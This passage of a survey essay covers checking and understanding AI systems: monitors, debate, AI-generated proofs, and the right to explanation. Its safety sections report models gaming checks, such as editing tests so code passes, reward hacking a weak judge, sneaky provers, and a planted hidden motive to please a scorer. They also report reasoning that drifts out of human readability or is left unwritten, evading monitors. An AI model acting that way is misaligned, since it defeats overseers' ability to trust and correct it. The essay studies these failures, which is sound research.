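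Someone also has to define a catastrophe, and the centre has spent little time on that recently. In its plan, the detector might be a group of AI systems that investigate each output. A model more capable than the detector could produce catastrophic outputs that the detector labels as safe, and even a correct estimate of the labels would then understate the risk of catastrophe.

The centre hopes to catch such cases with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would learn why a model's outputs normally look good and then flag any output that looks good for a different reason. For example, the programs an AI system writes might usually pass their tests because they work. If one passes because the system changed the tests, the method should flag it, even though the results look the same. Winer thinks this would solve both deception and the gaming of rewards, but says that nobody has turned it into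 a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and the centre has mostly set the method aside while it studies why models do well.

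## AI systems that interpret and judge other AI systems

The Alignment Research Center's estimators don't yet work on trained networks of any useful size, but developers already use AI systems to check other AI systems. An AI checker might describe what happens inside a model, read the model's written reasoning, or judge whether its answer is right. A person then has to understand only the checker's report, but still needs a reason to believe it.

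### Models that describe the inside of other models

In 2023 OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to explain single units, or neurons, in the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about weather". It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's responses to passages. The closer the predictions were to the real responses, the higher the explanation scored.

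No person has to judge such an explanation, so the method can cover far more neurons than people could study by hand. But an explanation can predict when a neuron responds without showing what the network uses the response for. The scores can also mislead. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in the data for such tests that may let a scorer do well while ignoring the explanation.

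Interpretability agents take over more of a researcher's job. They form a hypothesis about a circuit, test it on the network and revise it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes scoring an agent by whether it reproduces the explanations in six published studies by human researchers. But the agent may remember those studies from its training. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) therefore tests agents on networks whose circuits researchers know in advance. This solves the problem only for artificial networks, because nobody knows in advance what circuits a commercial model contains.

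Other systems describe a model's internal state directly in English. As a model processes text, its layers pass along lists of numbers called activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language the text is in. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and finds that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right.

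A question can also prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by not asking one. Their method works like this:

1. Researchers record an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a few paragraphs of text.
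3. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and corrects the reconstructor's errors.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A system that always guesses the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 10 and the reconstructions' average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

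This training rewards any text from which a copy of the model can recover the numbers, even if the text is false or unreadable. The two copies could in principle end up using a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

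A bigger problem is that the verbaliser often made false claims about what was in the text the model had been reading, and this did not become rarer with training. It was more reliable about broad themes than about details. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, it might name a king the passage never mentions. People can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way.

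Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers, using the small model Qwen3-8B. One test was to identify when a book was written. The model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the book's text, so the descriptions revealed information in its activations that it could not report when asked.

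Every test score rose early in training, but later some kept rising while others fell, even though the reconstructions were still improving. The reconstruction score, which guides training, is therefore an unreliable measure of how useful the explanations are. One of the main reasons people want to understand a model is to predict whether changing the prompt would change its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better for this than reading the transcript.

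### Reasoning written in words

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it because models learn to write from human text. Most current models also need it to solve hard problems. A model does a limited amount of computing for each piece of text it produces, so it has to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation.

According to Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, monitoring a model's chain of thought gives people a chance to spot its intention to misbehave before it acts. They take the idea from *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak and others, which called the opportunity new, but also fragile because changes in training or design could remove it.

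Emmons and colleagues wanted to know early if that was happening. Nobody can yet measure directly whether written reasoning matches a model's internal computation, so they ask something easier. When a model solves a hard problem, could the person who asked the question follow the reasoning to the same answer? They grade two properties from 0 to 4:

- **Legibility** is whether the person can follow the text. Gibberish scores 0, and so does text in a different language from the question.
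- **Coverage** is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Filler with no reasoning in it scores 0.

A complete proof in a language the reader doesn't know has full coverage but no legibility, while clear English that skips the main calculation is legible but has incomplete coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded five leading models from 2025 on both measures. It graded only correct answers, because a confused model may write confused text for reasons unrelated to openness. The models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage.

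### Text that only a model can follow

Nothing in the later stages of training requires a model's reasoning to stay clear. Developers often reward a model only for reaching the right final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this kind of training sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language. Training a model to imitate worked examples does limit the drift, because the examples stay fixed.

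*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points to two factors that may slow the drift. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and the model still has to write final answers that people understand.

Text that people can't follow may still be useful to a model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study in which removing the unintelligible parts of a model's reasoning made its answers considerably worse. In other work, researchers shortened text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use. An AI monitor may therefore be able to follow reasoning that a human overseer cannot.

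An AI system that judges another can't count on being able to read its reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller trained the same model several times on the same problems, each run developed its own odd habits of language. They suggest that models trained on the same tasks might eventually be unable to read each other's reasoning. The reasoning would then help only the model that wrote it.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits how well a model can do, and suggest that the most capable models can't be made easier to monitor without losing performance. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because their measure of drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a question, and a model gives the wrong one with probability ε. The drift in the answer alone is

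½ ln(½ / (1 − ε)) + ½ ln(½ / ε)

This is about 1.6 when the model is wrong once in 100 times and 3.9 when wrong once in 10,000, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0. A model could write perfect English throughout and still "drift" just by getting the answer right more often.

Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model reasons as people do on a problem people get wrong, but gives the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English that few people would have thought of. Their evidence from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is more persuasive. When DeepSeek penalised a model for mixing languages in its reasoning, the text became more readable but the model performed worse.

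### Models that write less down

A model can also become harder to monitor by leaving out some of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, Sol acted as the monitor and answered questions about another model's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor's score is the share of cases with the behaviour that it flagged, multiplied by the share of cases without it that it cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

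Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote at length, the gap mostly disappeared. But in one test on health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons it gave seemed unrelated to the change. A person could fully understand that reasoning and still not learn what had influenced the answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible. It also describes how an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. Readers who can't follow the original reasoning have to trust the interpretation.

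Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on five conditions. The model must need to reason in writing, and the text must be readable and reflect the real computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour in the text, and reading it must reveal more than watching the model's actions would. Their audit covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026. No company had reported the measures Davies and Bearman recommend for all five conditions, but each measure had been reported by at least one company.

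Legibility scores alone would miss much of this change. Coverage scores would detect more of it, but Emmons and colleagues apply them only to problems hard enough to require written reasoning. As models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, coverage scores will apply to fewer problems.

### How a weaker judge can check a stronger party

An AI checker can also judge a model's answers without explaining how the model works. The theory of interactive proofs gives some reason to think this can work even when the checker is weaker than the model.

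Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend always gets this right if they can see two colours, but has to guess if they are bluffing about two identical balls. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls differ, without seeing the difference.

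In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a limited verifier questions it. A good procedure is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

These guarantees assume that the verifier carries out the check correctly. If the colour-blind person swaps the balls in a pattern the friend can guess, 20 right answers prove nothing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when people question a language model, neither side is reliable enough for these guarantees to hold. A person may get a check wrong even after being told how to do it, and an honest model may fail to answer a fair question.

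### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner.

A chess problem shows why debate might help. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win within ten moves, and the other denies it. With 30 options at each of 20 turns, there are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible lines of play, far too many for a judge to examine. Instead, the debater making the claim can play White and the other can play Black. The judge then follows a single game, checking that every move is legal and seeing whether White wins within ten moves. If both debaters play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

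*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the general result that, with optimal play, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But if the player arguing against a claim misses the one move that refutes it, the judge will believe something false.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, which might be wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a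 difference that could easily be chance.

This evidence is encouraging but modest. Guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy, so 57.6% is only slightly better than chance. The debate group had also started below 50%, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief. Those people's accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only made them unsure enough to guess.

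Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Developers would mostly use debate in training, where a model has many chances to learn what its judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge that could solve only 66.7% of them. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and the model earned reward if the judge decided the answer was right. The model's rewards soon rose while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

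In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer key instead of the judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers had to limit its word count, but the limit also kept it from explaining some objections properly.

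### Answers written to be checked

A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and others tried this on school mathematics problems in 2024. An honest prover learned to write convincing correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover learned to write convincing wrong ones, and a small verifier learned to tell them apart. As the verifier got better at spotting wrong solutions, the honest prover had to make its work easier to check.

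This lowered accuracy. According to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the model solved about 60% of the problems, while one trained only to be right solved about 80%. Kirchner and others called the difference a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee split the work between two models. One learns to solve problems, and the other translates the finished solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translator is rewarded for convincing a verifier when the solution is right and penalized for convincing it when the solution is wrong. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%. When Kim and Lee trained a single model to do both jobs, it got only 22.3% right.

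The translation has to preserve the solver's answer but not its reasoning, so the version people read may have little to do with how the solver found the answer. People can still use it to check the answer, just as they can check a path through a maze without knowing how the AI found it. But it may be useless for learning what the solver tends to do.

Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow. Their training also required known correct answers. Someone would have to show that the translator behaves the same way on problems without known answers.

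### Why trust the checker?

If one model checks another, people need a reason to trust the checker, and a third model brought in to check it would need one too. For formal proofs, people can solve this problem by using a proof checker small enough to study closely. They can't do the same with an AI checker, because it is usually about as hard to understand as the model it checks. For example, the verbaliser that describes a model's activations starts out as a copy of that model.

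One response is to use several checkers, but as with proof checkers, this helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of faults, and half of those are of a kind that none of them can detect. Then about 5% of faults get past all three, compared with 0.1% if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding more checkers of the same kind can't bring the figure below 5%.

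Checkers are likely to share such blind spots when they come from the same company or learn from similar data. Emmons and colleagues replaced their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 2.5 Flash to see whether the original grader favoured its own text, and got similar results. This makes simple self-preference less likely, but the two models are from the same family and could easily make the same mistakes.

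Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of three to seven AI judges also suggest that such judges tend to make the same errors. No method of combining the AI judges' views significantly improved the panel's accuracy, while weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When the judges in a panel were alike and discussed the question, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed panels this pattern reversed, so differences between judges may matter more than their number.

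Developers can also plant a fault and see whether the checker finds it. Emmons and colleagues did this by scrambling text and deleting steps, and the grader's scores fell as they should. In a harder test, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave a model a hidden motive to please the system that scored its answers, which led it to do things like put chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor without access to the training data behind the motive found it 12% to 15% of the time when it could read descriptions of the model's activations, and less than 3% of the time when it could not.

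Such tests show how much a tool helps and how often it fails, which here was at least 85% of the time. They may still make the checker look better than it is, because the people running them know what they planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from the part of the network where earlier work had located the hidden motive. When they used a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned the motive, although they mentioned some of the odd habits it produced. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

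A checker that passes such tests may still fail on stronger models. Developers might have each generation of models check the next, to keep each gap in ability small. But if each check has an independent 95% chance of working, ten checks in a row will all work only about 60% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight game. In that study, debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

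The chain can also end with something a person can judge directly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had been left in the original language. After that, nobody had to trust the descriptions, because anyone who could read both languages could see the problem.

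Other findings can't be confirmed this way. The same method suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by making test prompts more realistic and by adjusting the model's internal sense of being tested, and the measure generally changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that it would have changed the same way if the model had only registered that a prompt looked artificial, without believing it was being tested. Two people reviewing hundreds of these descriptions could agree on what each one meant and still not know which explanation was true.

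## Understanding as an aim of mathematics and science

Tests, proofs, formal explanations and AI checkers are all ways of finding out whether something is correct. But many mathematicians also want to understand proofs they already know are correct. If understanding is their aim and correctness is only a requirement, no checker can replace understanding.

### What proofs are for

In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", William Thurston argued that the real question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and he treated proofs as one part of the answer. He gave the example of people new to computers who print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then realize that they wanted to understand the primes rather than have a list of answers.

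Tymoczko had objected that no mathematician could survey the proof of the four-colour theorem. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubt, and that people who accepted the theorem still wanted a proof they could understand. A better proof checker would make the theorem more certain, but it wouldn't make the proof easier to understand.

Mathematicians returned to the essay in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs faster than people could read them. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, quotes it at length and proposes redefining a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling that proofs were always a proxy for understanding, and that they are a worse proxy now that machines can produce them without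 understanding. Sanderson wants academics to get the credit for a "motivated explanation" that they used to get for solving an open problem. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Terence Tao, who similarly wants more emphasis on "proof digestion", including the search for the right proof of a theorem rather than the first one.

Thurston expressed this view three decades earlier, when computers threatened few mathematicians' jobs. So it would be unfair to dismiss it as an excuse, although mathematicians have an obvious interest in defining their work as something AI hasn't taken over.

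People who share Thurston's aim can still disagree about what to do with a proof nobody understands. Brian Conrad called it "completely outrageous" that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without fully understanding it. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage replies in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that a proof once needed an author who understood it, but no longer does. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal, and ends the post by saying that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin. Persiflage seems right, since other people can't learn from a proof that its author keeps private.

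In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make a more ambitious argument. They point out that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable, meaning mathematicians could grasp the ideas and pass them on, and they think proofs needed both properties to justify belief in a theorem. A proof gives people a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle a reader can go through it alone.

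Ordinary proofs do this even though they have gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation is that someone could turn them into formal proofs, which treats readable proofs as approximations to a formal ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem whichever ideal they choose, so the dispute is about what proofs are for. The point about not taking anyone's word is weaker than it looks. Anyone with a large enough computer can check Alpöge's proof without trusting him or Claude, whereas most mathematicians have to take an expert's word for a long proof outside their field. The point about ideas is stronger, because someone who runs a checker learns that the theorem is true but gets no ideas from the proof to use on the next problem.

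### Checking first and explaining later

People often think they understand a proof that turns out to be wrong, which is a good reason to put reliability first. Hales did this with the Kepler conjecture. Referees could not fully check his original proof, so he followed it with a formal one. On this view, people should establish that a theorem is true before they look for the explanation, because trying to explain a false result wastes time.

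The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good test of whether the explanation does follow. The conjecture concerns polynomials *p* that take *n* bits and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the output changes when someone flips it:

Inf*ᵢ*(*p*) = average over all inputs *x* of (*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))²

According to the conjecture, some bit must have an influence of at least a fixed power of Var(*p*)/*d*, up to a constant factor, where Var(*p*) is the variance of the output and *d* is the polynomial's degree. For example, the average of *n* bits has degree 1 and variance 1/(4*n*). Flipping one bit changes the average by 1/*n*, so each bit has influence 1/*n*², which is 16 times the square of the variance.

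This would limit what quantum computers can do. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *t* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*t*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the polynomial hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, this takes few steps on most inputs, so a quantum computer can't be exponentially faster on yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

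In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that its research system had found with an unreleased Anthropic model. Two days later, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had checked it and other experts had understood it. An attempted solution he had blogged about in 2019 had turned out to be wrong.

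In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain the new proof in four main steps and relate each one to earlier research. The central idea is a fractional certificate, which puts a weight on each bit of an input *x* to a polynomial *p*. For any other input *y*, the weights on the bits where *x* and *y* differ must add up to at least |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)|. Earlier researchers had shown that a polynomial of degree *d* has certificates with total weight at most about *d*². The AI system's proof shows that when the total weight is this small, some bit must be influential.

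A reader of this account learns which part is new, and that the degree matters only in the part already known. Blanc and colleagues also describe a counterexample to a conjecture that two other researchers had hoped to use in a proof. A list of checked steps wouldn't make any of this explicit.

They also proved a weaker theorem than the AI system had, to make the argument clearer. For a fixed variance, doubling the degree divides the original guarantee by 2⁶ = 64 and theirs by 2¹² = 4,096. Someone who cared only about the strongest theorem would have no reason to publish the weaker one.

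Other people used the proof within days. Before writing *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder had spent four months on their own approach, with help from ChatGPT, but lacked one ingredient. They found it in the 60-page *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). They needed only a special case, which they proved again themselves and fitted into their method. When a colleague asked whether their argument also covered the polynomial version, they worked out that it did.

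This is strong evidence that explanation can follow verification, though the conditions were favourable. The proof was fairly short and built on work the experts knew, and some researchers had organised their careers around the problem. Blanc and colleagues also used Anthropic's public models to help understand the proof, and had probably seen it before the announcement.

OpenAI's mass release of proofs in October was less encouraging. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the results, said the paper on it read like the work of someone "on psychedelics". One day is far too soon to judge, but a month later Aaronson wondered whether there would ever be time to digest it all. People will probably explain the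 results that many of them care about and leave many others unexplained.

### The Riemann proof two weeks later

By early December, people had an outline of the Riemann proof but not an explanation of its hardest part. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into 14 components and summarises the argument in three parts:

1. A bound limits how unevenly the primes can be spread over certain long stretches of numbers.
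2. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would make the primes more uneven than the bound allows, so there are no such zeros.
3. The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is ½. Since there are none on one side, there are none on the other.

The second and third parts use well-understood mathematics. The difficulty is in the first, which combines several advanced areas of number theory. The outline therefore shows why the bound is enough to prove the hypothesis, but not why the bound is true. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

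Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If there is none, people should be able to grasp the concepts, though they may still struggle to see how the parts fit together. Many mathematicians are interested in trying. Hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

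### What it takes to understand a proof

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) compares understanding a proof with understanding a program, which was the subject of Letovsky's PhD thesis in the 1980s. Letovsky's software searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each with a reference to a library. If ten lines of code put a list in order, a reader who knows what sorting is can replace them with the word "sort". The program gets shorter, and the reader can see what it does.

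Letovsky suggests that a proof is easier to understand when it is short relative to a library of definitions and theorems that people share. If the same 40-line argument appears 100 times in a proof, it takes up 4,000 lines. Someone who notices the repetition can state the argument once and cite it in one line each time, which takes 140 lines. AI systems may make proofs harder to understand by failing to shorten them in this way.

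Compressing a file doesn't usually make it easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi pointed out about neural networks. Letovsky's account can explain why, if the library consists of ideas people already know. If an AI system wrote 5,000 new definitions and then proved a theorem in ten lines, nobody would understand the proof without learning the definitions. Even the shortened Riemann proof, at 76,000 lines, is far too long for anyone to keep in mind.

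Understanding a proof depends on more than its length, because a person can follow every line of a short proof and still not see why it works. Letovsky admits to using "comprehensibility" and "insightfulness" interchangeably when they may differ. Blanc and colleagues precede their short proof with a fairly long overview that relates each step to things their readers know and discusses which variations would work. Someone who has learned this can say which assumptions the proof needs and what would go wrong without them.

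### Doing science when AI is better at it

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, extend the argument from mathematics to science. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument doesn't depend on AI's current flaws. They then imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They argue that people should use its answers but would still have lost something that science exists to provide.

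They hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding". This understanding is collective because no single person has to grasp everything, as long as people understand the parts and can question one another. It is durable if each generation passes on the ability to explain and challenge the results. They would let researchers delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still explain and challenge the results without AI.

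They give two reasons for requiring understanding. One is that it is valuable in itself. The other is that people need it as a check, because an AI system that has been accurate so far may fail on new subjects or pursue aims that people don't share. Until people can confirm its reliability and alignment independently, some of them have to understand enough to catch its mistakes. (Heidari and Mohseni's third reason, collective self-determination, supports a separate requirement that people decide which questions matter.)

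Heidari and Mohseni accept that the need for a check would "weigh less" if people solved alignment and could verify that they had. Understanding would still be just as valuable in itself. Something similar has already happened in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a theorem without anyone trusting the AI system that proved it. As long as people can read the theorem's statement, they mostly don't need to check the proof themselves. Mathematicians who still want an explanation want it mostly for its own sake or for the ideas it gives them.

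Their replies to objections show how much weight the remaining reason can bear:

- **Insisting on understanding could cost lives.** They would let doctors use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia. Papers would label such findings as verified but not yet understood. They concede that money spent on explaining old results is not available for finding new ones, and that in an emergency speed may matter more.
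- **Scientists already rely on experts they can't check.** They reply that the expert is a person whom others can question. If only an AI system has the answer and no human understands it, the community as a whole has a gap.
- **Science loses understanding all the time.** They reply that when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the knowledge usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers. AI can take over the task and the checking as well, leaving nobody who understands either.
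- **AI systems could count as members of the scientific community.** They reply that their principle concerns human understanding, because science serves human ends.

The first reply is sensible, but it makes understanding one good to weigh against others, and sometimes to postpone. The last reply is the weakest. If understanding is valuable in itself, it isn't obvious why an AI system's understanding would be worth less than a person's, and the appeal to human ends makes understanding sound like a means again.

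*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers a harder case, in which AI systems make discoveries using mathematics that they can share with one another but can't explain to people. Trying to understand these discoveries might only slow progress. The paper still favours explanation, even if other methods ensure accuracy and alignment, because people need explanations to steer AI research towards discoveries that AI systems can't yet make. This reason would weaken as the systems improved.

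None of this usually requires people to understand the AI system itself. Blanc and colleagues could explain the Aaronson–Ambainis proof without knowing how the model had found it. The exception is when the knowledge exists only in the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. A public database holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist could look up every shape and still not know why proteins fold as they do. If the network has learned the reason, someone would have to interpret the network to find it.

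### Whether people can do new work

Using Heidari and Mohseni's labels requires a way to tell when a finding has gone from verified to understood. King proposes testing whether scientists taught by the AI system can solve, predict or design things they couldn't before. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves passed a small version of this test when they did better on new positions.

New results that only use the theorem wouldn't pass this test, since mathematicians spent decades deriving results from the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it, without a proof. To show that they understood the proof, mathematicians would have to use its ideas, for example by adapting the bound on primes to a problem the proof doesn't cover. Huffstutler and colleagues did something like this with the Aaronson–Ambainis proof when they took one inequality from it and built a different argument around a special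 case.

People should also have to do the new work without AI, or the test may measure the AI system's abilities instead of theirs. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors, and did not save significant time. The Aaronson–Ambainis case does not clearly meet this stricter standard, because AI helped Huffstutler and colleagues develop their approach.

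A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the result alone can't show whether the explanation was poor or the discovery was beyond what any person could learn.

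## Reasons owed to people, and the ability to govern AI

Scientists can usually wait for an explanation, but a person denied a bank loan may need one within weeks to decide whether to dispute the decision or apply elsewhere. If the bank's model made a mistake, an explanation could help the applicant find it. The bank's obligation to give a reason is less obvious if the model correctly predicted that the applicant would not repay.

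### Knowing the rules in order to plan and object

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right that covers both cases. One example is IMPACT, a complex model that Washington, D.C., used to identify poorly performing teachers. Its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

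- to have an informed say in what the rules are
- to plan around the rules, for example by getting the qualifications that a job requires
- to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness

These abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

A correct decision removes only part of this interest. An applicant who would have defaulted has no mistake to complain about, but still needs to know what to change before applying again. They may also think the rule is unfair, even though the bank applied it properly. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* makes a similar point about planning, arguing that even a reliable and fair algorithm can undermine people's autonomy by hiding how they could affect its results.

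Vredenburgh's argument counts against the premise that people want to understand AI only for correctness and warranted trust, since planning and objecting are separate purposes. But it still treats explanation as a means, so something else that let people plan and object could in principle replace it.

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations help with fairness, trust and governance, but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. One could object that this still makes explanation a means to something else, namely dignity. The best reply is that giving someone reasons is part of treating them with respect, much as an apology is part of making amends and not just a way to make the other person feel better.

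On that view, an explanation has some value even if the person can do nothing with it. This is plausible when a court sends someone to prison, but much less plausible when a shop's software denies someone a discount. The value also has limits, since most patients would prefer a correct diagnosis without reasons to a wrong one with a considerate explanation.

### Whether an appeal could do the same work

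Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right, because an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right.

The obvious alternative is a right to appeal. The law could even require a person to review every refusal, so applicants would not have to work out whether they had grounds to appeal.

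This works badly when the applicant knows something the reviewer doesn't. Suppose a model gives someone a low score because of an unpaid debt, but the debt belongs to another person with the same name. A reviewer who repeats the assessment from the same file will reach the same result. The applicant could clear up the mistake quickly, but only if they know the debt counted against them.

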